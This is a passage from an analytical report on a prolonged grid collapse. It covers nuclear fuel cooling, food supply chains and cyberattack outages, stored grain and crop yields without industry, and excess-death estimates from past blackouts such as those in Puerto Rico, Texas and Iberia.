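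The loops can also help a recovery once some power is back. If operators restore one small island and connect a fuel terminal, a telephone exchange and a waterworks, three large generators can stop burning diesel and trucks can load faster. Operators who know which customers matter most to the restart could reconnect them early, even those that use little power. Petermann and colleagues proposed a similar approach on a smaller scale, in which local generators, preferably renewable, would supply important public buildings as islands during the blackout. They recommended a trial to find out whether this was practical and affordable.

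### How nuclear plants stay cool

A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds of losing the grid, but its fuel goes on producing heat as radioactive atoms decay. A standard approximation for this heat is

P / P₀ = 0.062 · (t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2))

P is the heat output t seconds after shutdown, P₀ is the normal output, and T is how many seconds the reactor ran before shutdown. A reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat and has run for a year would still produce about 30 megawatts an hour after shutdown, 13 after a day and 7 after a week. The heat falls quickly at first and then very slowly, so the plant needs cooling long after shutdown.

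When a nuclear plant loses grid power, emergency diesel generators run its cooling pumps, and batteries keep the instruments working while the generators start. Many reactors can also drive a pump with their own steam. NRC guidance recommends storing enough diesel for at least seven days, and the regulator says most sites have room for more. By the formula in that guidance, a generator producing 5 megawatts burns about 32,000 liters a day, roughly one tanker truck's load. The United States has about 55 nuclear power sites, so a modest number of trucks could supply them all if the roads and fuel terminals were working.

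Used fuel spends years in deep pools of water near the reactor, and these need cooling too. If the pumps stop, the water warms to boiling point and then boils away. The time to reach boiling is

t = M · c · ΔT / P

M is the mass of water, c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree (about 4,200 joules), ΔT is the temperature rise and P is the heat from the fuel. A pool holding 1,400 tonnes at 30°C, with fuel producing 3 megawatts, would boil after about a day and a half and then lose around 115 tonnes a day. If the water started 7 meters above the fuel, the top of the fuel would be exposed about a week later. At 1 megawatt, it would take nearly four weeks in total for the fuel to be exposed. These figures are illustrative, since the heat depends on how recently workers moved fuel from the reactor. Exposed fuel could overheat and, in the worst case, catch fire and release radioactive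 material.

Keeping the fuel covered with water takes little equipment. Replacing 115 tonnes a day means pumping about 80 liters a minute, which a small diesel pump can do without electricity.

### The petition on long outages

In March 2011, days after the Fukushima disaster began, Thomas Popik petitioned the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on behalf of the Foundation for Resilient Societies. He argued that a solar storm could shut down the grid for a long time, while backup power at nuclear plants would last only a few days and used fuel needs cooling for years. He asked the NRC to require that the pools holding this fuel have cooling and water supply systems able to run for two years using only on-site power, without fuel deliveries or operators.

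The NRC accepted part of this in a 2019 rule, which requires plants to have plans for bringing in outside help during a long loss of power. In May 2025 it denied the rest. It said a solar storm might cause local grid failures but was unlikely to cause a widespread, long-lasting one, citing better storm forecasts, new grid standards and a finding that more than 80% of the highest-voltage transformers can withstand the currents such a storm induces. It also argued that plants had a week of fuel on site and contracts for more, and that government agencies could help with deliveries. The emergency pumps for the pools run directly on diesel, so a grid failure would not stop them.

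The NRC's view of solar storms fits most of the evidence. But one study it relied on, EPRI's 2017 simulation of voltage collapse after a nuclear pulse, only weakly supports that view because it did not test how long the power would stay off.

The denial is also less convincing for long outages with other causes. Some commenters raised cyberattacks, and the NRC answered by describing how plants protect their own digital systems. Those protections do not help if an attack keeps the surrounding grid down for weeks. Other commenters worried that operators might be unable to reach the plants. The NRC pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic, when plants kept running despite staff shortages, but roads, phones and fuel supplies were working then.

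After the first week or so, safety would depend on the fuel loop. Nuclear plants would probably be among the first to get diesel, and there are few enough of them that supplying them seems feasible even in a very bad blackout. Keeping the pools safe for longer would also take little fuel. A small pump burning a liter an hour needs less than 9,000 liters a year, under a third of a tanker load. Building a system that could run unattended for two years without repairs, as the petition asked, would be far harder.

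## Food and other supply chains

Feeding people takes far more transport than keeping nuclear fuel cool. A million people need about 600 tonnes of food a day even if they eat only dry grain, and much of a rich country's food travels hundreds of kilometers. Some countries store enough food to last more than a year. There, the first shortages after a grid collapse would come from failures to transport food rather than a lack of food.

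### From order to delivery

When a supermarket sells a tin of beans, the till records the sale and software adds another tin to the shop's next order. The order goes to a warehouse that serves many shops. Workers there use software to find the right shelf and truck. Another program bills the shop, and a bank moves the money. The warehouse orders from food manufacturers, who order grain and packaging. Imported goods also pass through a port, where a database records where each container is and which driver may collect it.

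Each company holds enough stock to cover the expected wait for its next delivery, plus a margin for mistakes, so companies with fast, reliable deliveries hold little. A shop that receives bread every morning needs little more than a day's supply. Small stocks save money and reduce waste, but when orders or payments stop, shops can run out of food even if a warehouse an hour's drive away is full.

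### Software failures with the power on

Companies have lost these systems several times while the electricity stayed on. In late June 2017, the NotPetya worm made all applications and data at the shipping company Maersk unavailable. Its ships kept sailing, but affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). The Los Angeles terminal stayed closed longer, from June 27 to July 1. Employees used WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes to get containers moving again.

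SecurityWeek reports that Maersk's staff handled 80% of the normal volume by hand while technicians reinstalled software on 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. The reinstallation took ten days, but Maersk's chairman said it would normally take six months, according to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*. The company was also lucky. Wired later reported that the only surviving copy of the records controlling access to Maersk's network was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the server before the worm could reach it.

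The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 hit many companies at once, but its cause was known almost immediately. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed by then. Many kept crashing each time they started, so they could not download the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. CrowdStrike said 97% of affected systems were running again after six days. Delta Air Lines took about five days to recover and canceled about 7,000 flights.

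The closest example to a food shortage began on June 5, 2025, when intruders broke into the systems of United Natural Foods (UNFI), a large American grocery wholesaler. The attack interrupted deliveries to shops across the country, including Whole Foods, and forced UNFI to process orders by hand, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. UNFI restored its core ordering and billing systems after about three weeks. Modern Distribution Management's *UNFI Says Cyberattack Cost is up to $400M in Sales* reports that some distribution centers recovered more slowly than others.

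UNFI lost $350 million to $400 million in sales, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025). Extra labor, spoiled food and inefficient manual work cost about $20 million more. Cybersecurity Dive reported sales of $7.7 billion for that quarter, or about $85 million a day, so the lost sales equal roughly a fifth of three weeks' business. If most of the loss fell within those three weeks, UNFI kept about four-fifths of its business, much like Maersk.

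Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker, could not improvise in the same way when a cyberattack stopped its production for five weeks from September 1, 2025. It restarted its factories in stages, beginning with an engine plant (JLR 2025), and production returned to normal only in mid-November (JLR 2026). In the last three months of the year, JLR's deliveries to dealers fell by 43% from a year earlier, while dealers' sales to customers fell by only 25%. JLR was also phasing out older Jaguar models, but the difference suggests that dealers softened the shortage by selling cars they already had.

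The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent nonprofit, estimated that the cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected 5,000 businesses (MCAC, *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history*, 2025). The modeled range was £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion (Wells, 2025). JLR's own cyber-related costs were £196 million in the first affected quarter (WardsAuto), so most of the damage was lost production, much of it at other companies. The British government backed a £1.5 billion loan to help JLR and its suppliers (Automotive Logistics).

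| Failure | Worst disruption | Time until close to normal | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | Terminals stopped for 2 to 4 days | 2 weeks | $200–300 million |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Millions of computers crashed within hours | 6 days for 97% of systems | Over $5 billion |
| UNFI, 2025 | Core systems down for about 3 weeks | More than a month at some warehouses | $350–400 million in sales |
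| JLR, 2025 | No production for 5 weeks | About 11 weeks | £1.9 billion to the British economy |

Food is easier to supply by hand than car parts, because a shop missing a fifth of its usual products can still feed people, while a car missing one part is unfinished. Food distribution should therefore recover more like Maersk than like JLR. But the companies in these cases could still use phones, buy replacement computers and pay their staff. Except in the case of CrowdStrike's customers, most businesses around them were also working normally, and shops could buy some of what UNFI failed to deliver from other wholesalers. A grid collapse would remove most of these advantages at once, so if the software has also failed, restoring deliveries after power returns would probably take about two weeks at best.

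### The first days: shops and homes

Planners often assume that a supermarket holds about three days of stock, but this varies widely between products. A shop may have a few weeks' supply of rice but only a day's supply of milk. If every customer buys twice as much as usual, three days of stock lasts a day and a half, and the food ends up in the homes of people who arrived early and had cash.

Payments could fail before the shelves are empty. A shop with no power or data connection usually can't take cards, and many people carry little cash. Sweden's central bank has worked with banks and retailers to let people buy food and medicine by card for up to seven days without a connection. Shops could also write down what trusted customers owe, but that is difficult in a large supermarket where staff don't know most customers.

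American food safety agencies advise that, without power, a closed refrigerator keeps food safe for about four hours and a full freezer for about two days. Households would have to eat fresh food first, then flour, rice, pasta and tinned food, much of which needs water and a way to cook. After Typhoon Faxai cut power to about 934,000 Japanese households in 2019, repairs took about two weeks, and more than half of the affected households could not do daily tasks such as cooking, according to Yang and colleagues.

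Household food stocks are hard to measure and are smallest where people have little money or storage space. Germany's civil protection office recommends keeping ten days' worth of food. That would last through Spain's 2025 blackout and, for many people, through most of the outage in Lloyd's milder cyberattack scenarios, but not through several weeks without deliveries.

### The next months: grain and animal feed

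The food in a country's warehouses and grain stores could feed it for much longer than the food in its shops. The most detailed estimate for the United States is in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025), a study of whether Americans could survive if every crop died at once. Unlike a grid collapse, that disaster would leave power, factories and roads intact, but the estimate of stored food is useful in both cases.

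The number of days that stored food would last is

t = C · (1 − w) / (N · k)

Stored food would last C(1 − w)/(Nk) days, where C is the number of kilocalories in storage, w is the share that people waste, N is the population and k is the number of kilocalories each person eats per day. Richards uses a US population of 332 million, an average of 2,100 kilocalories each and waste of 13%. The population needs about 697 billion kilocalories a day. Stored crops contain about 494 trillion kilocalories in September, just before the corn and soybean harvests, so they would last 494 trillion × 0.87 / 697 billion, or about 617 days.

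| Source of food in September | Days with no waste or spoilage | Days after waste and spoilage |
|---|---|---|
| Stored crops and crop products | 709 | 617 |
| Stored meat, dairy and eggs | 32 | 24 |
| Live animals | 165 | 44 |
| Total | 906 | 685 |

Even at the year's lowest point, the total is about 22 months. In December, after the harvests, crops alone would last almost 70 months.

These figures depend on people eating grain that now goes elsewhere. Americans eat only about 17% of the calories their farms produce. Another 27% is exported, 21% feeds livestock, and 18% becomes biofuel or other non-food products. Richards estimates that chickens return only 12% of what they eat as food, pigs 8% and beef cattle 3%, so a tonne of corn feeds many more people when eaten as cornmeal than when fed to cattle.

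A blackout would spoil relatively little of this food. Meat, dairy and live animals provide 68 of the 685 days, so losing all of them would cut the total by about 10%. Grains, oilseeds, cooking oil and sugar make up 89% of the calories in stored crops. Dry grain keeps for months without refrigeration, but it can spoil in less than a year if it isn't kept dry and fairly cool.

A diet of corn, soybeans and wheat would supply enough protein and fat but too little of several vitamins, including A, E and B12. About 42 grams of beef a day would provide enough B12. Keeping some cattle on grass would therefore help, but feeding them grain would waste food.

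Richards calculated how long stored food would last in the ten most populous countries, using records from just before each crop's harvest. On this stricter measure, it would last 18 months in the United States, 20 in China and 21 in Indonesia, but only 9 in Russia, 7 in Mexico, 6 in Brazil, about 4 in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, and 3 in Nigeria. A blackout that stopped trade would be most dangerous for countries that import much of their food and store little.

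### Why distribution could fail first

Moving enough grain is physically possible. If Americans ate only corn, they would need about 222,000 tonnes a day, including an allowance for waste. That is about 9,000 truckloads of 25 tonnes each, or 20 long freight trains. If each truck made a 1,000-kilometer round trip and burned 350 liters of diesel, the fleet would use about 3 million liters a day, or about 0.5% of normal American diesel use.

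The grain is also in fairly few places. About 8,000 large storage sites away from farms hold around 65% of the country's major crops in September. Richards calculates that the average site could feed one person for 22,500 years. At that rate, the sites together would feed the whole country for about six and a half months, but Richards's other figures imply closer to ten months, so the estimate per site may be too low. Most of the sites are in farming regions, while many people live on the coasts.

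Someone would still have to decide which grain store supplies which city. Many grain stores load trucks with electric conveyors, so they would need generators or improvised equipment. Mills would have to grind the corn, or families would have to boil it for a long time. The grain's owners would want to know who was paying. A government could promise to pay them later, but this would work only if its officials could reach them and they believed the promise.

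Distribution has failed before in countries with plenty of food. In 2008, an ice storm caused food shortages in China even though the country had not run out of grain. The power outage affected only part of the country, so supplies would probably become more uneven after a national collapse than they did then.

Sending relief from a region with power to one without it is much easier than organizing a whole country without phones. Early in a restart, operators could also connect a grain store, a mill and a rail yard to the same power island. Together, these could supply food to several cities.

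### Harvests without industry

Stored food helps people last until the next harvest, which also depends on industry. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) uses a model to estimate how much yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall if a global catastrophe stopped industry from supplying farms. These crops provide 57% of the calories and 61% of the protein that people eat.

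They divided the world's farmland into a fine grid and compared yields in places with different amounts of nitrogen, pesticide, irrigation and machinery. The model also accounts for temperature, moisture and soil. It has the form

ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

μ is the expected yield, each x is a condition such as the amount of nitrogen, and each β measures how strongly that condition affects the yield. The logarithm means that the effects multiply. For wheat, going from the highest nitrogen use in the data to none cuts the yield by 45%, and doing the same with pesticides cuts it by 39%. A field that lost both would keep 0.55 × 0.61, or about 34%, of its yield. Most fields use less than the maximum, so the average loss is smaller.

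In the first phase of the scenario, which lasts a year, farmers still have fuel for their machines, but they can't use powered irrigation and have only leftover fertilizer and pesticides. The leftover nitrogen equals about an eighth of a normal year's use. In the second phase, these stocks are gone. People and cattle do the work, and the only added nitrogen comes from the working cattle's manure.

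| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do relatively well in the first year because they take nitrogen from the air, but their yields depend heavily on machinery. Industrial farming regions have the largest yield losses. In North America and Oceania, losses reach almost 48% in the second phase, and parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75%. Africa's average loss is about 26% because many of its farms already use few industrial supplies, but those farms also produce less food per hectare to begin with.

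The first-year estimate relies on a generous assumption about diesel. Moersdorf and colleagues compare farming's annual fuel demand, equal to about 111 million tonnes of oil, with world diesel stocks of about 147 million tonnes. Farms would use three-quarters of those stocks, while hospitals, waterworks and trucks competed for the rest. The researchers leave gasoline for transport, but most heavy trucks can't burn it. Unless some refineries restarted, either farms or other users would run short before the year ended.

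Moersdorf and colleagues acknowledge that losses in the second phase would probably also be larger than their model predicts. They had no suitable global data on seeds, crop varieties or farmers' skills. Most corn farmers buy new hybrid seed each year, and seed saved from those plants often performs poorly. The model also overestimates yields where they are already very low. In the model, rice yields rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which is hard to believe and makes the predicted loss too small. An earlier estimate, based on a return to preindustrial yields, was a 60% fall.

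However, the scenario assumes that industry fails everywhere and does not return. Comparing different places may also exaggerate the effect of fertilizer, because farms that can't afford it often have other problems, such as poor roads or little access to credit.

Some countries could still have enough food after a 48% loss. If American production fell by that much, it would still equal about three times what Americans now eat, because so much of the harvest goes to exports, animal feed and fuel. But the model predicts only yield per hectare, not how many hectares people could plant. The United States harvests about 80 million hectares of corn, soybeans and wheat. At the study's rate of one working animal for every 5 hectares, farming that land would take 16 million trained cattle, and although the country has plenty of cattle, almost none have ever pulled a plow.

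### Food from factories

Some researchers have looked for ways to produce food without farming. Richards finds that the most promising option for the United States is to grow edible bacteria on natural gas, a method that companies already use to make animal feed. Feeding the whole country would take 16% of its annual gas production, 6% of its electricity and more than 700 large new plants, which would cost about $530 billion to build.

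This would help if crops failed while industry kept working. A grid collapse is nearly the opposite, since crops in the fields would survive but factories would stop. Most of the options with the greatest potential depend on systems that a blackout would shut down.

| Option | What it would take, or could provide, in the US | Needs working industry? |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria grown on natural gas | All calories, from more than 700 new plants | Yes |
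| Sugar made from wood | About half of all calories, from converted breweries, ethanol plants and paper mills | Yes |
| Crops under artificial light | About 7 times the country's electricity production | Yes |
| More fishing | About one extra month of food per year | Boats and fuel |
| Mushrooms grown on logs | 5–10 tonnes of wood per person per year | No |
| Duckweed grown in ponds | Roughly 1,000–10,000 square meters per person | No |

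Wood sugar is the industrial option most likely to help during a partial recovery, because it can be made in existing factories. Richards estimates that a typical converted pulp mill could make enough sugar to meet the calorie needs of about 69,000 people. Some of these mills generate power from waste wood, but they would still need chemicals and spare parts. Sugar also contains no protein or vitamins, so it could only supplement other food.

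Even with industry intact, the gas-fed bacteria might come too late. Synonym Bio, which helps biomanufacturers with financing and development, worked with Richards on a construction schedule and estimated that the first large plant would normally take almost 50 months to reach full production, and a later one about 42. Aggressive shortcuts, including construction around the clock, might cut these times to 29 and 22 months. A disaster in September would leave about 22 months of stored food, so even with the shortcuts, the first plants would reach full production just as the food ran out or several months later. Richards describes some of the shortcuts as probably unrealistic if the country had to build hundreds of plants at once.

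Low-technology foods are more useful as supplements than as a country's main food supply. Growing oyster mushrooms for everyone would require 10 to 20 times as much wood as Americans now harvest. The logs take about six months to produce a first crop, and in one study 30% of the trials produced nothing. About 43 to 72 grams of dry duckweed a day could give a person enough of an important fatty acid that mushrooms lack.

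### Farming and feeding people without the grid

Grain already grown would be a better starting point than any of these new foods. People can eat corn and soybeans meant for animals if chemicals or mold have not contaminated them. Local authorities could hand out dry grain with simple cooking instructions, or run large kitchens so that thousands of families would not each need fuel. In the past, people stored grain underground without electric cooling, sometimes for more than ten years.

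Keeping existing tractors running may be the most valuable measure for farms. A hectare of rapeseed yields roughly 1,200 liters of oil, and plowing, planting and harvesting a hectare of grain takes perhaps 80 liters of fuel. On these illustrative figures, farmers could fuel their machines by planting rapeseed on about one hectare in 16. In 1915, by comparison, American horses and mules ate the produce of about a quarter of the country's cropland. Many diesel engines must be modified to run on pure vegetable oil for long, but modifying them seems easier than breeding and training millions of animals.

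Fertilizer production is also concentrated enough for operators to prioritize. The United States has 35 plants that make ammonia, the basis of most nitrogen fertilizer, according to Richards. They run mainly on natural gas, so they would need little electricity from a partly restored grid. If even half restarted before the next planting season, American yields would be well above those in the second phase of the model. The plants would also need working pipelines, and the fertilizer would have to reach farms within a few weeks of planting.

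Moersdorf and colleagues recommend using the first year to make tools and wagons, set up communications and teach farmers to control pests by rotating crops. They also suggest research into simple foods such as nutrients extracted from leaves. Farming that depends less on industrial supplies would make a country more resilient, but organic farms may need more land to produce the same amount of food, and farming by hand needs many more workers. An expert quoted in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* argues that organic farming "is not the solution" and that farmers respond to economic incentives.

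Larger food reserves would help with almost any cause of shortage. World food stocks usually last only 4 to 7 months, as Moersdorf and colleagues note, but building them up quickly would raise prices for people who already struggle to buy food. Governments could also agree in advance not to ban food exports in a crisis. Such bans can spread between countries and leave importers without food while exporters still have a surplus. However, a government facing shortages at home might break the agreement.

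Little of this has been tried at the necessary speed. Maersk's employees could replace their software with phones and paper because they already knew the business, and they had to do it for only ten days. Few American farmers have worked without engines, and few cities have practiced distributing grain without phones or electronic payments. If a first attempt went badly, farmers could lose a whole growing season, since a field planted two months late may produce almost nothing.

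## How many people would die

Researchers have measured deaths only in blackouts where food and help kept arriving from outside. In those blackouts, about one extra person died for every 100,000 person-days without power. At that rate, a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would kill about 7,000, and a year without power across the United States would kill a little over a million. Witnesses have told Congress that a year-long blackout could kill 90% of Americans, or about 300 million people. The two year-long estimates differ mostly because of whether people could still get food and water.

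### Official tolls and excess deaths

Official death tolls usually include only the deaths that a doctor or medical examiner has linked to the disaster. Someone whose heart fails on the stairs of a dark apartment building may not be counted. In Puerto Rico, forensic officials had to confirm every death from Hurricane Maria, which meant bringing the body to San Juan or sending an examiner to the town. In December 2017, more than two months after the storm, the official toll was 64.

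Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, which are the deaths above the number expected for that place and season:

E = O − P

O is the number of people who died, and P is the number a statistical model predicts would have died over the same days without the disaster. The model is fitted to data from earlier years and accounts for the season, long-term trends and often the weather. This method includes indirect deaths that death certificates don't link to the disaster, but it can miss a small effect amid the normal variation in deaths. For example, BuzzFeed News (2021) found no clear excess in Texas after Hurricane Harvey in 2017, although the storm killed about 100 people there.

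### One-day blackouts in New York and Iberia

The 2003 blackout hit New York City when temperatures were above 90°F. Anderson and Bell's *Lights Out: Impact of the August 2003 Power Outage on Mortality* used a model of the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how many more people died during the blackout than expected. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and non-accidental deaths by 25%, or about 90 extra deaths in total. The 95% interval for the non-accidental increase is 12% to 41%, so the true total could plausibly be from about 40 to 145.

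Anderson and Bell found that the risk of death stayed slightly high for the rest of August. If some of the people who died would have died within days anyway, deaths should instead have dipped below normal soon afterward.

The evidence from Spain and Portugal is weaker, although the 2025 blackout affected far more people. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) tested three models on daily deaths since 2010 and used the one that predicted best. It estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the two days after it (95% interval 28 to 300), and 6 in Portugal (−65 to 73). Over the full week, Spain's estimate fell to 72, with an interval that includes zero. This may be because some very frail people died only a few days early, or because the extra days added noise.

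García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, got a similar figure from Spain's mortality monitoring system, 147 extra deaths in three days. But the uncertainty interval for that estimate includes zero, and the excess was only the twelfth highest of the 162 three-day periods they compared. They could not tell whether the blackout caused the extra deaths. They found the largest excess among people aged 65 to 84, while Konstantinoudis and Riou instead found it among women aged 85 and over.

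Konstantinoudis and Riou's estimate deserves more weight because they validated their model and adjusted for temperature. Their figure of a 2.4% increase in deaths looks wrong, though. Spain normally has about 1,160 deaths a day at that time of year, so 167 extra deaths over three days would be an increase of nearly 5%.

The blackout also disconnected the monitoring system from Spain's death registries for several days. In a longer collapse, a government might not know how many people were dying, or where.

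### Three months in Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria is the best evidence about long outages. For *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018), Kishore, Marqués and colleagues surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households in early 2018, partly because the government had refused to share its death records. By the end of 2017, the households had gone an average of 84 days without electricity and 68 without water. The households, with about 9,500 people in total, reported 38 deaths after the hurricane, an annual rate of 14.3 per 1,000, compared with about 8.8 in the same months of 2016. Applied to the whole island, the difference came to 4,645 excess deaths by December 31.

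The 95% interval is very wide, from 793 to 8,498. At the 2016 rate, a sample of that size would have had 23 or 24 deaths, so the estimate is based on about 15 extra deaths, each representing more than 300 on the island. Kishore and colleagues thought the true number was probably higher, because nobody was left to report a death in a one-person household. Adjusting for this raised their estimate to 5,740.

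George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, which the island's governor commissioned, used death records to estimate 2,098 excess deaths from September to December and 2,975 through February, with an interval of 2,658 to 3,290 for the longer period. The survey's estimate of 4,645 covers the same months as the 2,098 figure, though people often compare it with 2,975. The survey's interval includes 2,098, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The George Washington estimate is more reliable because it is based on every registered death instead of a sample.

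Its interval still looks too narrow. The university had to use travel data to estimate how many people left the island between September and February, about 8% of the population. A smaller population should have fewer deaths, so a higher estimate of departures raises the estimate of excess deaths. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* compared the number of death certificates with that of a year earlier and found 1,650 more, a little over half of the university's figure for roughly the same period. The university's adjustment for people leaving probably explains much of that gap.

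It is harder to say how many of these deaths were due to lost power rather than to the storm. Relatives blamed about a third of the 38 deaths in the survey, or about 13, on delayed or interrupted medical care, and nearly a tenth directly on the hurricane. Since there were 15 or so extra deaths, interrupted care could account for most of them. But blocked roads and wrecked clinics also interrupted care, so some of those deaths may not have been due to lost power.

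Kishore and colleagues also found no significant link in their survey between remoteness and the death rate, although the most remote areas waited much longer for power. This makes it less certain that deaths rise with each day without power, but with only 38 deaths, they could easily have missed a link. Researchers at George Washington University found that the risk lasted longest in the poorest municipalities and among older men.

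### Cold and lost power in Texas

BuzzFeed News estimated that Texas had 702 excess deaths in the week of the February 2021 freeze, with an interval of 426 to 978. It trained its model on data from 2015 to 2019 and subtracted deaths from COVID-19. The state's final count was 246 deaths, including 161 from cold (Insurance Journal, 2022). The state's count is lower even though it covers a longer period, from February 11 to June 4 (Texas Tribune, 2022).

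Neighboring states had the same storm without the widespread outages, and their deaths did not spike, according to KUT (2021), a Texas radio station, so cold alone seems unlikely to explain the Texas deaths. The cold killed people mainly because their heating had failed. The comparison is imperfect because the other states are smaller, which makes a spike harder to see, and because nearly half of the people on the main Texas grid also lost running water. The same outage in mild weather would presumably have killed fewer people.

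Nursing homes allow a closer comparison, because some lost power and others nearby did not. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations Among Florida Nursing Home Residents* found that after Hurricane Irma, deaths in homes that lost power were about 25% higher in the first week, and about 10% higher over 30 days, than in homes that kept it. In Texas, *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* also found higher mortality in homes that had lost power or water. These comparisons remove much of the effect of the weather, although the homes that lost power may have been in places the storms hit harder.

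### What people die of

In recorded blackouts, people have died mainly from interrupted medical care, heat or cold, failed medical equipment, carbon monoxide poisoning, fires and accidents. In Puerto Rico, 14% of households had trouble getting medicine and almost 10% had trouble using breathing equipment that needs electricity. In New York City, 7.6% of households include someone who relies on electrical medical equipment, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*.

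*Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists other possible reasons for the New York deaths, including climbing stairs when elevators stopped, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies. These are plausible, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

Other deaths come from trying to manage without electricity. A quarter of the Texans who lost power heated their homes with gas ovens or stoves, and 8% lit a grill or smoker indoors, according to the Texas Tribune (2021). The state counted 19 deaths from carbon monoxide and 10 from fires. These deaths would be among the cheapest to prevent, with battery-powered alarms and warnings sent before phones fail.

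### Deaths per person-day

Dividing excess deaths by person-days puts these blackouts on one scale:

r = 100,000 · E / (N · t)

N is the number of people who lost power, and t is the average number of days they went without it. Estimating t takes most of the work.

- **New York:** *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* puts the city's population at over eight million. Some areas had power back early the next morning, after about 13 hours, and the last after 29. An average of 21 hours gives 7 million person-days.
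- **Spain and Portugal:** Konstantinoudis and Riou's data cover about 55 million people, who lost power for about ten hours. That is 23 million person-days.
- **Puerto Rico:** An average population of 3.2 million and 84 days without power give 269 million person-days by the end of 2017.
- **Texas:** The University of Houston's *Winter Storm 2021 and the Lifting of COVID-19 Restrictions in Texas* found that 69% of people on the main grid lost power, for an average of 42 hours. The grid serves about 26 million people, so the total is about 31 million person-days.

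| Blackout | Excess deaths (95% interval) | Person-days (millions) | Deaths per 100,000 person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | 90 (about 40–145) | 7 | 1.3 (0.6–2.1) |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025, three days | 173 (about 20–320) | 23 | 0.8 (0.1–1.4) |
| Puerto Rico, 2017, death records | 2,098 (1,872–2,315) | 269 | 0.8 (0.7–0.9) |
| Puerto Rico, 2017, household survey | 4,645 (793–8,498) | 269 | 1.7 (0.3–3.2) |
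| Texas, 2021 | 702 (426–978) | 31 | 2.2 (1.4–3.1) |

The intervals in the last column reflect only the uncertainty in the number of deaths. The New York interval is a rough inference from the percentage increases, and the Iberian interval treats the errors in the two countries as independent. The person-days for Texas come from an online survey that asked people a month later how long they had been without power. If respondents overstated that time, the true rate is higher.

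The four events together had 3,063 extra deaths, using the death records for Puerto Rico, over about 330 million person-days without power. That is 0.93 extra deaths per 100,000 person-days. Puerto Rico accounts for four-fifths of the person-days, so it largely determines this rate. In Spain, about 2.4 people per 100,000 die on a normal day, so an extra 0.93 means deaths rise by about 40% while the power is off.

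Among the short blackouts, the rate was lowest in Iberia's mild spring, higher in New York's heat and highest in the Texas freeze. That order makes sense, but three events are too few to establish it, especially when their intervals overlap. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of an outage around Tokyo, found little effect on deaths.

Surprisingly, the rate in Puerto Rico was no higher than in the one-day blackouts. Medicines and generator fuel run out in a long blackout, but this may be roughly offset because the frailest people die early and households learn to cope. Puerto Rico also received food, water, fuel and repair crews from the mainland, so there is no good reason to expect the steady rate seen there over three months to hold without outside help.

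### A week for 100 million people, and a year for a country

GovAI's week-long scenario comes to 700 million person-days. At 0.93 deaths per 100,000 person-days, about 6,500 people would die. Excluding the survey, the lowest and highest rates in the table give roughly 5,000 to 16,000 deaths. The death toll from a blackout in a hard winter would probably be near the top of that range.

Even the top of the range could be too low. Help would have to reach thirty times the population of Puerto Rico, and in their German study, Petermann and colleagues expected most medical care in the blacked-out area to break down by the end of the first week. But few people would starve in a week, so the estimate is probably not a hundred times too low.

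If the whole United States lost power for a year, its people would spend about 121 billion person-days without electricity, using Richards's population figure of 332 million. At the same rate, about 1.1 million people would die, with a range of 0.9 million to 2.7 million. About three million Americans die in a normal year, so 1.1 million more would raise deaths by over a third.

This estimate describes a year-long blackout in which people have food, water and medical care about as good as Puerto Rico had in late 2017. It is therefore closer to a minimum for a country without outside help, not a forecast.

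### Where the 90% figure comes from

James Woolsey, a former CIA director, gave the best-known version of the claim to a Senate committee in July 2015. Power Magazine's *Expert: 90% of U.S. Population Could Die* reports that he described two estimates, two-thirds and 90%, of how many Americans would die within about a year from hunger, thirst and social disruption. He said the EMP Commission's 2008 report dealt with the matter briefly.

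Two months earlier, Peter Pry, who had worked for the commission, told a House committee that the commission estimated up to nine in ten people would die. The blog Energy Skeptic reproduces much of Pry's testimony and also quotes a much more cautious warning from the commission itself. In a sentence that gives no number, the commission wrote that failures might reinforce one another until the damage had "irreversible effects on the country's ability to support its population".

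The 90% figure entered the congressional record at a House hearing in July 2008. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, in which an electromagnetic pulse attack leaves 90% of Americans dead after a year. He asked William Graham, the commission's chairman, whether this was realistic. Graham said it was in the right range but acknowledged that nobody had experienced such a loss. He reasoned that a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time.

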